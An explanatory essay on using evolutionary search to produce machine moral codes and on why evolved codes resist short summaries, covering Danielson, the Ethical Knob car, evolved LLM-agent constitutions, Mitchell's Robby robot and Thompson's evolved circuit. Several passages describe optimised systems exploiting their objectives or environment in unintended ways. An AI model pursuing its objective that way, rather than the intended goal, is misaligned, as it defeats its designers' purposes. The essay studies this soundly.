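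The philosopher Peter Danielson applied this kind of experiment to ethics. David Gauthier had argued in *Morals by Agreement* that rational, self-interested agents would accept moral constraints on their own conduct, and Danielson tested the idea with programs in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. A player in these games could examine the other's decision procedure before choosing, so cooperation could be advantageous even in a single round. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does the same, except that it defects against players who would cooperate regardless, so it does better wherever such players exist. In a 1998 chapter Danielson turned to genetic programming, which evolves the players instead of relying on the theorist to think of each one.

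The reciprocal cooperator is an awkward result for a theory of morality because it cooperates with agents like itself but exploits those that cooperate unconditionally. Someone who defines morality as whatever constraints self-interested agents would accept may be content with that. Anyone else will want a reason other than its score to call it moral.

### Learning morals from what people do

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean start from human conduct instead of payoffs. The agent in their 2016 paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, begins with data on how people typically behave and a set of dispositional traits, or settled tendencies to act in certain ways. From these it learns to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, and in a new situation it predicts a behaviour consistent with its training cases. Howard and Muntean propose neuroevolution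 as the method. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), they considered extending the model to NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights.

Their example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat ethics" of 1974. Hardin imagined 50 people in a boat with room for 60, and 100 more in the water asking to come aboard. Taking in everyone would sink the boat. Taking in ten would mean choosing which ten and giving up the safety margin. Hardin argued for taking in nobody.

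A programmer could write a rule for this case, such as "fill the empty places, children first". But Howard and Muntean think that moral agents should not work by following rules, and they describe their model as an illustration of moral particularism, the view that no finite set of principles settles every case. The main argument for particularism is that a fact can count in favour of an action in one setting and against it in another. Ten empty seats are a reason to take people aboard in calm water, but in a rising storm they may be a reason not to, because the extra weight could sink the boat. If every consideration can vary in this way, any set of rules will eventually give a wrong verdict, however many exceptions its writers add. Particularists think people of good judgement do not need such rules, because they have learned from many cases what matters in each.

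Particularism supports evolved networks less than it seems to. Once evolution has finished, the network's weights are fixed, and it applies the same formula to every case. That formula is itself a finite principle, though a very long one that the designers never had to state. Particularism also implies that a single detail can make two similar situations morally different, so agreement with the training set is weak evidence that the network will judge the next situation correctly. A human judge can at least notice the odd detail and stop to think.

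A more basic objection is that patterns in data on human behaviour are not in themselves norms. In lectures recorded in the notes *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (La Forgia and Orlandi, 2021), the legal philosopher Giovanni Sartor distinguished positive morality, the moral rules that a society accepts, from critical morality, which is what is correct whatever the society accepts, and which people use to criticise the accepted rules. Data on typical behaviour do not amount even to positive morality, because people often break rules that they accept. If most drivers speed past a school, a network trained on their driving learns to speed there, even though the drivers themselves would probably say that this is wrong.

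Howard and Muntean build on moral functionalism, which offers a possible answer. On this theory, words like "right" get their meaning from their place in the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share, so a machine that captured the whole network would have captured what "right" means. But defenders of the theory, such as Frank Jackson, appeal to the beliefs people would hold after long reflection and criticism, which nobody has collected as data. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons also give a well-known counterexample, in which the shared moral beliefs on an imagined planet like Earth follow a different pattern. When its inhabitants call an act right and people on Earth call it wrong, the two groups seem to disagree about the act. If the pattern fixed the meaning of "right", they would only be using the word in different senses.

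One way round the objection is to train on verdicts instead of behaviour. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, begin with a set of cases whose morally correct outcomes are given. Their model treats a moral decision as a weighing of reasons, and a genetic algorithm estimates each reason's weight. In one toy case, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier that day, is looking at it. The promise and your own pleasure each weigh 2 in favour of eating the cake yourself. The niece's hunger weighs 3 and her pleasure 2 in favour of giving it to her, while the theft weighs 3 against. These add up to 4 for eating it and 2 for giving it away. The weights in this example are stipulated, but in the full system the algorithm searches for weights that yield the right verdicts in the known cases,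 then applies them to new ones.

A person can read the evolved weights because each one belongs to a named reason. Alcaraz and colleagues also leave room for particularism by letting one consideration weaken, strengthen or cancel another. But people supply both the verdicts and the list of reasons, and evolution only finds weights that make the reasons produce those verdicts.

### A car that sets its own ethical knob

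Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), three legal scholars, had meanwhile proposed a different source for a machine's values. A self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident may have to choose between its passenger and a pedestrian, and *The Ethical Knob* suggested that the passenger should decide in advance by setting a dial. The motive was partly legal. In slides on the proposal, Contissa and colleagues argue that the law can excuse a human driver who stays on course to survive, even if three pedestrians die, but they doubt that any jurisdiction would excuse a company for programming the same choice beforehand.

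In the simplest version the dial has three settings: altruist, impartial and egoist. A finer version lets the passenger assign a weight y to their own life, between 0 and 1, and leaves 1 − y for the other person's. Suppose swerving kills the passenger with probability q and going straight kills the pedestrian with probability p. The car swerves if

$$y\,q < (1-y)\,p, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad y < \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

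With y = 0.6, q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. It would go straight if the passenger set the dial above 0.64. If swerving carries a 10% risk for the passenger and going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian, the threshold rises to 0.91. At a setting of 0.95, the car would therefore go straight and kill the pedestrian to spare the passenger that 10% risk.

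Contissa and colleagues worried that everyone would choose the selfish end of the dial, which would leave everyone worse off, since everyone is sometimes a pedestrian. They simulated 1,000 cars over 1,000 generations. Each car began with a random setting and changed it with experience, and each individual choice carried a penalty, which could represent a fine, a higher insurance premium or a bad conscience. The population quickly converged on egoism when the penalty was low, and it converged on altruism when the penalty was high.

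Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *A Genetic Approach to the Ethical Knob*, let the car set the knob itself. The car was meant to learn from experience of collisions how to trade off its passengers' ethical preferences against social values. *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a student's notes on a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the four researchers, describes the design. The car estimates how many pedestrians are present, how badly it might hurt them, who the passengers are and how badly swerving might hurt the passengers. It also knows the moral attitude that the passenger has selected. A neural network uses this information to set the knob, which determines whether the car turns or goes straight. Each individual in the population is one network, representing one car. The networks behave randomly at first, and the genetic algorithm searches for their weights.

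The fitness function compares each car with its community. A car is rewarded if it turns when the average car would go straight, because it has done more than average to reduce the risk of losses, and penalised if it goes straight when the average car would turn. The assessment also includes the passengers' attitude, legal sanctions and social norms.

A simplified version shows how such a rule affects a population. Let the reward be r and the penalty s, and suppose that turning lowers the rest of the car's score by c because its passenger would rather be safe.

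- Where most cars go straight, a car that turns gets r − c and a car that goes straight gets 0, so turning spreads if r is greater than c.
- Where most cars turn, a car that turns gets −c and a car that goes straight gets −s, so turning persists if s is greater than c.

If the reward r and the penalty s are both larger than c, the population becomes altruistic wherever it starts, and if both are smaller it becomes selfish. If the penalty is larger than c and the reward smaller, either behaviour can persist, and which one does depends on the starting population. So a car can behave altruistically because its designers made the reward large, or because it happened to evolve among altruists.

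According to La Forgia and Orlandi, the researchers treated the test as a classification problem. Turning was correct in some situations and going straight in others, and accuracy was the share of cases in which the network's knob setting led to the preferable action. Since the fitness function defines which action is preferable, high accuracy means that the algorithm met the designers' criteria, whether or not those criteria were right.

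Counting victims gives a more independent check. The team compared the evolved cars with three others: one that always minimised the number of victims, one that always maximised it, and one that always took the optimal action according to the fitness function. The optimal car sometimes lets more people die than necessary because the function also gives weight to its passenger's preferences. That may be defensible, but it is a moral position that the researchers took before the first generation. They concluded that suitable rewards and sanctions can lead the cars to converge on socially valuable behaviour. The cars had no memory of earlier accidents, and the team left tests in a traffic simulator for later.

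More recent work on the same dilemma replaces evolution with learning from human feedback, but people still have to choose what to reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trains a driving policy on a weighted sum of rewards. The default weights are 0.3 for built-in safety constraints and 0.7 for a model of human annotators' preferences. A further term for explicit ethical principles, such as a penalty proportional to the number of people injured, is off unless the experimenter turns it on.

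### Evolving a written constitution

A moral code is hard for people to discuss if it is stored in a network's weights. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a code in plain English. Their genome is a constitution, a list of rules that each have a name, a few sentences of guidance and a priority. Agents run by a language model receive the constitution in their instructions and decide what to do.

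Two teams of three agents live on a 6-by-6 grid for 40 turns. One team needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 of stone and 30 gems to build a market. On each turn an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, giving something away, stealing or attacking. An attack kills its target a quarter of the time. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited least, so four of the six die whatever they do, and each agent has a motive to hold the others back.

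The fitness function is

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C,$$

with negative results counted as zero. P is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. V is the share of agents alive at the end. C is conflict, the number of aggressive actions divided by ten and capped at 1. With at most two survivors out of six, V cannot exceed one third, so the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The search began with a deliberately vicious constitution that told agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. It ran for 30 rounds on three islands of ten constitutions each. A language model wrote each new version from the current one and its score, productivity and conflict rate. Each candidate's fitness came from two simulations. The first round removed conflict and brought the score to 0.104. By round 18 the best constitution told agents to gather whatever their team lacked most, which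 raised the score to 0.517, and in round 23 the rule "Deposit First" raised it to 0.577.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the winner with the vicious constitution and two others. One consisted of three general principles (be helpful, be harmless, be honest). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus model wrote the other in a single attempt. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
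|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicious starting point | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. Agents carrying something their team needs must deposit it at once. They must keep their own deposits above those of the lowest teammate, gather when they are empty-handed, and head for whatever is in shortest supply. They may share a surplus, and they should broadcast only when they find a rich spot. The last rule forbids attacking and stealing except in immediate response to an attack. Agents under the three general principles spent 62% of their actions on social behaviour, mostly messages about their plans, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents following the same definite rules can predict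 one another and have little need to talk.

This is a useful finding about coordination, but its size is less certain than it appears in the table. Two of the winner's ten runs came from the search, which had picked that constitution because it scored well in them. This has little effect on the average, since the other eight runs would have averaged 0.545 even if both had reached the ceiling of 0.6. The productivity figure of 91% is a bigger problem. Six agents act for the first ten turns, then five, four and three, for a combined total of 180 turns. The published rules let an agent gather one unit per turn, so the agents could collect at most 180 of the 300 units they need, even if depositing took no time. The simulator must therefore have worked differently from its description. All four constitutions presumably ran in the same simulator, so their ranking may still hold.

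The competition was also weak. The three general principles were not written for this game, and no person tried to write good rules for it. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print leaves out the scoring formula and includes the statement that there is "no explicit winner". Claude had one attempt and no feedback. The model that wrote the evolved versions received the results of each, and its prompt included a question about whether agents were wasting turns, which points fairly directly towards less talk.

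### Where the values enter

The evolved constitution and the three general principles had identical survival and conflict figures. The difference between their S scores, 0.249 and 0.556, therefore comes entirely from productivity, which has a weight of 0.5 and was 30% in one case and 91% in the other. Kumar and colleagues call S a score for "societal stability", but it ranks peaceful constitutions by productivity alone.

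They justify the survival term by John Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of a society. The term can't protect the worst-off in this world, because the Overseer kills four agents under any constitution. A rule can lower survival by encouraging agents to kill one another, but it can't raise survival above one third. The evolved rule about staying above the lowest teammate helps the agent that follows it best, but if everyone follows it, four agents still die after working harder. A human society might first try to remove the Overseer, but no constitution in the search could do so, because the Overseer is part of the environment.

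The score also determined which kinds of help were rewarded. One failed constitution, "Altruistic Helper", scored 0.22, less than the three general principles, because its agents gave resources to one another instead of depositing them. Giving is classified as social behaviour, alongside messages, and only deposits count towards P. This fitness function would therefore select against generosity unless it led to faster building.

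Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of the three coefficients to check whether their result depended on them. The evolved constitution scored higher than the general principles every time. This would happen under any formula that gives productivity a positive weight, because the two are equal on survival and conflict and the evolved one is ahead on productivity. A more telling check would repeat the search with a different formula and see which rules it produces.

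Economists have long known that a formula of this kind contains a moral choice, and Kumar and colleagues cite the result that any particular way of combining people's welfare into one number requires "value judgments". Suppose one code gives three people welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. A fitness function that adds up welfare scores the first code higher, by 21 to 17. One that counts only the welfare of the worst-off person scores the second higher, by 5 to 1. A genetic algorithm would optimise for either function equally well, and nothing in the search would show its designers that they had picked the wrong one.

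People made the choice at a different point in each case, but always before the step that evolution automates. Axelrod chose the payoffs and the opponents. Howard and Muntean chose whose behaviour to treat as moral data, and Alcaraz and colleagues took the right answers as given. Iacca's team decided to reward a car that swerves when others would not.

Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "cooperative norms can be discovered rather than prescribed". Their evidence is that the agents started with a constitution of sabotage and ended with one of peaceful work, and that nobody wrote "Deposit First" for them. But the fitness function subtracted points for conflict, and dead agents can't gather wood, so peace raised the score in two ways. The evolved rule against violence even includes this reason: "Minimizing conflict protects score." That reason for not attacking people would no longer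 hold if the designers rewarded conflict instead of penalizing it.

The ethical knob simulation of 1,000 cars comes closest to a direct test. When the experimenters changed only the cost attached to individual choices, the population went from egoism to altruism. Each time, the process found the behaviour that scored best under the given costs. If it had been discovering a moral truth about passengers and pedestrians, the result should not have depended on the size of a fine.

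Axelrod's experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. Reciprocity was not in the payoffs, and it is a recognisable norm that people teach to children. For someone who agrees with Gauthier that morality consists of the constraints self-interested agents would adopt, a search that finds such constraints has found part of morality, and norms are no longer distinct from means to an end. This position is respectable, but it needs an ethical argument, and its defenders must also accept the reciprocal cooperator, which arises by the same route and exploits kind agents. If they reject it, they are using a moral standard that did not come from the payoffs.

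Designers can still learn something about values from evolution, because the results show them what their fitness function rewards. A value that sounds right as a formula may produce conduct that nobody wanted, and the lectures that La Forgia and Orlandi recorded include a warning about behaviour that satisfies the objective without being intended. A designer who sees "Altruistic Helper" fail may decide that the score is wrong to treat gifts as wasted turns, and rewrite it. In that case the designer makes the moral discovery, prompted by the evolved code.

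This works best when people can follow what the search has produced. The formula 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C fits on one line, and anyone can dispute it or the seven rules that came out of it. The car's values also fit on one line if only the knob setting matters, but the code that chooses the setting is a list of network weights.

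## Why is an evolved code hard to restate as a short set of rules?

Unlike the weights of a neural network, Robby's code is already a list of rules, and only 128 of them can ever apply. It is still hard to replace that list with a few rules that keep the robot's score and let a reader predict the effect of a change. Mitchell's three instructions are short enough, but a robot following them scores about 140 points less. Much of the difference comes from two tricks that only the evolved code uses.

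### A can left on purpose

Suppose three cans lie in a row from west to east, with Robby on the middle one and nothing else nearby. Under Mitchell's code, Robby picks up the middle can, moves to one side at random, say west, and picks up that can too. The third can is now two squares away and out of sight, so Robby, which has no memory, moves in a random direction.

Under the evolved code, the robot steps west and leaves the middle can where it is. After picking up the western can, it sees the middle one, goes back for it, and then sees the eastern one. The middle can serves as a memory by leading the robot back towards the eastern can. The whole sequence takes three moves and three pick-ups, the fewest any robot would need to collect all three cans from that position.

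Mitchell found the trick by watching both codes clean many different grids, until one kind of cluster stood out. In her Complexity Explorer lecture, she adds that the habit began as a fault. The best robot at generation 200 already walked past cans, which wasted time. Over the following generations, selection limited the habit to situations where it helped.

The genome that Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen print is much less tidy than a rule such as "leave a can if there are others on both sides". Of the 64 possible situations with a can underfoot, Robby picks it up in 38. In 19 of the other 26 it steps onto a neighbouring can, usually the western one. In four it moves at random, in one it steps onto an empty square, and in two it walks into a wall. The best one-line summary is probably "if there is a can to the west, go there first, otherwise pick up", but it agrees with the genome in only 47 of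 the 64 situations. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accordingly describe the marker strategy as a collection of sub-strategies that evolved independently, each for its own circumstances.

### The walk round the walls

Robby uses the other trick once most of the cans are gone. It circles the grid near the walls, turns inwards when it sees a can, and then resumes circling. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen compare this to a vacuum cleaner. Eight genes are enough to produce the circling on an empty grid.

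| What Robby senses | Position in the genome | Move |
|---|---|---|
| nothing nearby | 0 | east |
| wall to the east | 18 | north |
| walls to the north and east | 180 | west |
| wall to the north | 162 | west |
| walls to the north and west | 168 | south |
| wall to the west | 6 | south |
| walls to the south and west | 60 | east |
| wall to the south | 54 | north |

Robby goes up the east side, along the top, down the west side and into the south-west corner, then takes one step east. There the last gene in the table sends it one step north, so it crosses the grid along the second row from the bottom, where it can see three rows instead of the two it would see from the bottom row. A lap takes 36 moves, the same as a lap along the edge, but leaves 30 squares out of sight instead of 36.

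The two tricks are connected. When there is a can to the east of the one underfoot but none to the west, Robby picks up the can underfoot immediately in 14 of 16 situations. This is probably because Robby moves east by default and will go that way anyway, but would leave a can to the west behind without a marker. Reversing the direction of the sweep would make the marker rules wrong too.

### Parts that can't be changed one at a time

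Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013) use Robby in *Evolution and modularity*, the published version of their argument, to explain why evolved designs are hard to understand. (This version gives the hand-written code's score as 440 points instead of 420, so the evolved code's lead shrinks to 40.) Understanding something, in their sense, requires being able to answer what-if questions about it, and people do this for complicated things by dividing them into parts. A mechanic who knows what a car's battery does can predict what happens when it goes flat without thinking about the brakes.

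A code can be restated as a short set of rules only if it is modular, meaning that people can change and understand its parts one at a time. If every change to one part also alters how the others work, predicting the code's behaviour requires considering all of it at once, and human working memory holds only a handful of items. Designers normally build codes in parts for this reason. A genetic algorithm selects codes by scoring each one as a whole, so the codes it produces don't need to have separable parts.

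Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen find three obstacles in Robby. One is that no strategy has a dedicated set of genes. In the three-can example, Robby uses the genes at positions 13, 10, 9 and 1. Only the gene at 13, which moves Robby west off a can, looks odd. The others also control ordinary moves, such as walking towards a can to the east.

The strategies also interact, so changing a gene involved in the markers affects the sweep. Their value depends on the surroundings too, since a marker helps only where cans lie in clusters. The researchers write that almost "everything is relevant for everything". They accept that "marker" and "vacuum cleaner" are useful names for what Robby does, but the names can't be used to predict how many points a modified marker strategy would earn.

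A computer can answer such questions by loading the modified code, running a few thousand sessions and reporting the score. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept this and suggest that the understanding may belong to a person and a computer together. Their suggestion is reasonable for a proposed change to the code but less helpful for a change in the world, because someone has to think of that change before the computer can simulate it.

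### Why single effects don't add up

Geneticists use the word epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on the values of others. A small example with invented numbers shows how it defeats an attempt to explain a code gene by gene. Suppose that a robot scores 400, and that two changes are possible:

- Change A makes the robot leave a can in place when there are cans on both sides.
- Change B makes it turn back whenever it has just picked up a can and sees another behind it.

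| Code | Invented score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| neither change | 400 | – |
| A alone | 390 | −10 |
| B alone | 400 | 0 |
| A and B together | 408 | +8 |

With A alone, the robot leaves cans and doesn't return for them. With B alone, it rarely has anything to turn back for. Together they make the marker strategy. Anyone who measured the changes separately and added the results would predict a loss of 10, when the true result is a gain of 8. The difference is the epistatic interaction:

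$$\varepsilon = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 8 - (-10) - 0 = 18.$$

One interaction like this is easy to understand as a rule, such as "leave a can only if you will come back for it", but there might be many of them. Robby's 128 working genes allow 768 single changes, which a computer could test in an afternoon. They also allow 292,608 combined changes to two genes and about 74 million to three. Most of these combinations probably involve no important interaction, but the genome doesn't show which ones do.

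The example also shows that order matters in evolution. Selection removes A if it appears first, but B is harmless on its own, so it may survive by chance until A appears and makes it useful.

### What a few extra walls did

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen tested how much the evolved code depends on its surroundings by placing a few extra walls at random on the grid, and Robby's average score collapsed. They don't explain the drop, but the genome they print contains at least two possible causes.

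Suppose the grid is empty except for a new wall on one square of the east column. Robby walks up that column until the new wall is directly to the north. It senses walls to the north and east, which in the old grid occurred only in the north-east corner, so it steps west. There it senses nothing nearby, so it steps east again. It repeats these two moves until the session ends. A wall on any square of the east column traps it in a similar loop.

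Extra walls also activate genes that the program had never read, such as those for walls on opposite sides. If the new wall stands just west of the north-east corner, Robby enters the corner and finds walls to the north, east and west. The digit for that situation, at position 186, is 0, for "north". Selection had never acted on this digit, and it now makes Robby hit the wall on every remaining turn. More than thirty such genes become active when walls can stand anywhere.

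This is evidence against the strongest reading of Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's conclusion, that such designs are in principle beyond unaided human understanding. A person with a pencil can work out how one extra wall in an empty grid changes what Robby does, because only a few genes are involved. This is far harder with fifty cans scattered at random. In both cases the person has to trace Robby's steps, because the code has no general rule, such as "go round obstacles", that would give the answer directly.

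### Selection doesn't reward legibility

Two codes with the same average score have the same chance of becoming parents, even if one is short and the other is too complicated for its designer to understand. As a result, evolved codes accumulate several kinds of clutter.

A genome can carry parts that do nothing. Robby's 115 unread genes are an example, and they vary at random from one generation to the next, which biologists call neutral drift. Some genes that the program could read also have little or no effect. The digit at position 76 applies in the south-east corner when there are cans underfoot and to the west and the square to the north is empty. It moves Robby east into the wall, where it would stay for the rest of the session. The gene probably survived because Robby crosses the grid along the second row and normally clears the square west of the corner before entering the corner,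 so the gene is rarely used. A reader who didn't know this would take it for a serious fault, and a new sweep could make it one.

In genetic programming, the genome can also grow, and it usually does. Growth without a matching gain in fitness is called bloat. A typical example is the X in "if there is a can here, pick it up; otherwise, if there is a can here, do X", which can be a hundred lines long but never runs.

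Researchers have proposed several causes for bloat, which probably operate together. One is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, because dead code can take endless forms. Random changes that don't affect the score therefore tend to lengthen a program. Another is that dead code protects the working parts from crossover. If 10 of a program's 20 parts do the work, a random crossover cut hits a working part about 50% of the time, and most such cuts do damage. If the same 10 parts sit among 200, a cut hits them 5% of the time. The longer program's offspring are therefore more likely to work as well as it did, so its descendants spread through the population even though it is no better at the task.

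Dead code makes a program harder to read even though it has no effect on behaviour, because the reader has to prove that it is dead. This is easy in the example above, where the same condition appears twice, but it can be very difficult when the second condition is a formula that happens never to be true.

An evolved code also depends on its history. A task may have many good solutions that lie far apart, and separate runs of the same algorithm can settle on different ones. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call this path dependence. Robby very likely circles the grid anticlockwise because an early ancestor did, and a clockwise code would work just as well in a mirror-image grid. Human designers inherit arbitrary choices too, but they can usually say which ones were arbitrary.

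### A circuit that used the chip itself

Mitchell put the walls and cans in Robby's world, but an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s exploited physical effects that circuit designers take care to exclude. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes testing candidate circuits on a real chip rather than in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, made of cells that software can rewire. A genome of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of 100 cells in one corner. For each of the 50 candidates in a generation, a computer configured the chip, played ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and measured how much the average output differed between the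 frequencies. Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no outside components. The cells react within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to tell apart intervals about 100,000 times longer than that.

The run took two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, and from about generation 4,100 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then tried to find out which parts mattered. Tracing the wires showed that about half the cells and connections could not affect the output. A program then froze cells at a constant value one at a time and kept each one frozen if the circuit still worked. Thompson had to handle some cells by hand because their individual effects were too small for the program to detect, even though they mattered together, much as one would expect from epistasis.

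Only 32 of the circuit's cells were left. Several had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson froze them. Freezing one cell whose output led nowhere severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit depended on its exact surroundings, as Robby did. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although 100 more generations of evolution restored it. It worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved and made errors when the chip was hotter or colder.

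Later analysis found that the circuit's output changes only when the input wave drops from high to low. While the wave is high, the circuit stops all activity within about 20 billionths of a second, as far as the investigators could measure. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the wave drops, the output correctly reflects whether the high part lasted 50 microseconds or 500. A simulation failed to reproduce the effect, and so did a copy built from separate chips. The best guess was that an electric charge builds up slowly somewhere in the silicon, but nobody confirmed it.

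The investigators answered one useful what-if question without fully explaining the circuit. Every high part of the wave resets the circuit to the same state, so it is very unlikely to become erratic after long use. An engineer who wants to install the circuit may find that more useful than an account of how it measures time. The investigators got this answer by studying the reset, the one feature of the design that behaves simply.

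Thompson was not surprised that the circuit was tangled, because nothing in the genetic encoding favoured modules. Human designers avoid such tangles by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts can affect each other. Thompson left out those restrictions to see what evolution could do with all of the chip's physical behaviour, and it produced a very small circuit that nobody could fully explain.

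### When evolution does produce modules

Natural selection also doesn't reward designs for being easy to understand, yet animals have separate hearts and livers, so selection doesn't always produce tangled designs. Something in nature must favour modules, and researchers have tried to find it by adding candidate causes to simulated evolution.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that changing environments cause modular structure to evolve. They evolved small neural networks to look at a grid of eight pixels and detect certain patterns on its left and right halves. With a fixed goal, such as "a pattern on the left and one on the right", the networks were tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched every few generations between this goal and "a pattern on the left or one on the right", which has the same sub-problems but combines the answers differently. The networks developed one module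 for each half and a small final part that combined them, and only that final part had to change at each switch. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), which also suggests why changing goals of this kind can speed up evolution.

The result has been hard to repeat. In *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts from a research project on modularity, CallumMcDougall (2022) and two colleagues tried the neural-network experiment again. According to the project's *Introduction*, the networks were tangled under both fixed and changing goals, whatever the mutation rate, population size or method of selection. The team chose parents in a simpler way than the original experiment did, and they did not attempt a second Kashtan and Alon experiment that used logic circuits. They suggest that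 repeatedly switching between the same two goals may favour a network finely tuned to that switch, which need not be modular.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen tried something similar with Robby. They started with a grid without walls, then added outer walls, then random obstacles. Robby learned faster, but the population often lost its variety too early and never reached the best scores on the main task.

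A different proposal is that modules evolve when a network has to produce several partly overlapping patterns. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) studied a well-known test problem of this type in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* Ten simulated genes switch one another on and off, and the network must return to a target pattern after a random disturbance. After 500 generations, the network must also return to a second target, which matches the first in five genes and reverses the other five. Two separate modules of five genes would therefore be a natural solution.

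Modules appeared under some versions of the genetic algorithm but not others, and were rarer when the algorithm kept its ten best networks unchanged or selected parents more strictly. Qin and colleagues took 40 high-scoring but tangled networks and deleted every connection between the two groups of genes, which raised the score in 24 of them. In a typical case, removing 20% of the connections raised the score from 0.9472 to 0.9502. The algorithm had not found these better networks even though they were only a few mutations away and the mutation rule favoured deletions. The researchers can't fully explain this, but one likely reason is that they measured fitness on a fresh set of random disturbances in each generation, so gains of a few thousandths were easy to miss. In another model of gene networks, described in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory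 Networks*, modularity did not increase under any combination of settings.

### Charging for connections

The most convincing way to evolve modular networks is to penalise connections, which take up material and energy in a brain. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the eight-pixel task with a goal that never changed. They selected networks only for correct answers in one set of runs, and in the other also selected, less strongly, for a low total length of connections.

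They measured modularity with a standard score called Q. An algorithm divides the network into groups and compares the connections inside each group with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_i \left[\frac{l_i}{L} - \left(\frac{d_i}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

L is the total number of connections, l_i is the number inside group i, and d_i is the number of connection ends attached to the group's members. Two separate clusters with 10 connections each give Q = 0.5. If half of those 20 connections ran between the clusters instead, Q for the same two groups would be 0.

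After 25,000 generations, networks selected for performance alone had a median modularity (Q) of 0.18, while networks also penalised for connections had 0.42. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The median penalised network answered every pattern correctly, while the median network without the penalty got 98% right. When Clune and colleagues changed the goal from "and" to "or", the penalised networks adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65.

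Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found the same for hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. Without a penalty on connections, networks didn't evolve a hierarchy even when the task was hierarchical.

The type of mutation can also affect whether an evolved network is modular. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares two types. When mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number, a strength near zero stays near zero, so weak connections effectively disappear, and networks evolved toward modular goals become modular. When mutations add a random number instead, a connection that has reached zero soon drifts away from it, and modules don't form. The networks that learned Atari games from pixels evolved through the second type, with noise added to every connection's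 strength.

Some biologists think that evolution leans towards simplicity even when nothing penalises complexity. Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues made this case in 2022 with data on the shapes of proteins and RNA. When a genome works like a set of building instructions, a simple shape needs only a short instruction, and the rest of the genome can vary freely. If 10 bits of a genome determine the shape, about one random genome in a thousand will produce it, whereas a shape that needs 50 bits turns up about once in 10^15. Random mutation therefore produces simple shapes much more often, even before selection acts.

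This argument depends on how the genome produces behaviour, and it doesn't apply to Robby's table. The program ignores the same 115 genes whatever the behaviour, so every possible behaviour corresponds to exactly 7^115 genomes, and random variation is no more likely to produce any given simple behaviour than any given complex one. If the genome were made of general rules or short programs, random variation would favour simple behaviours. Bloat may still hide that simplicity from a reader, because an extremely long program can behave very simply.

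### An accident of the search, or a feature of the task?

An evolved code may be hard to summarise for one of two reasons. A short code with the same score may exist, but the search missed it because nothing favoured short codes. Or the task may have no short solution, in which case a human designer would face the same difficulty. In the first case, people can hope to simplify the code without losing performance.

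If a simple code scores as well as a complicated evolved one, the task did not require the complexity. Clune and colleagues showed this for the eight-pixel task by searching separately for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect scores throughout the range, from neat to very tangled. The task had simple solutions, but selection for performance alone did not favour them. The experiment by Qin and colleagues supports the same conclusion for many of their networks, which improved when the researchers cut out the tangled parts.

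A weaker but easier test is to repeat the evolution many times. If the runs end with similar scores but different arrangements, the details of any one arrangement are probably accidental. Features that appear in every run are more likely to come from the task.

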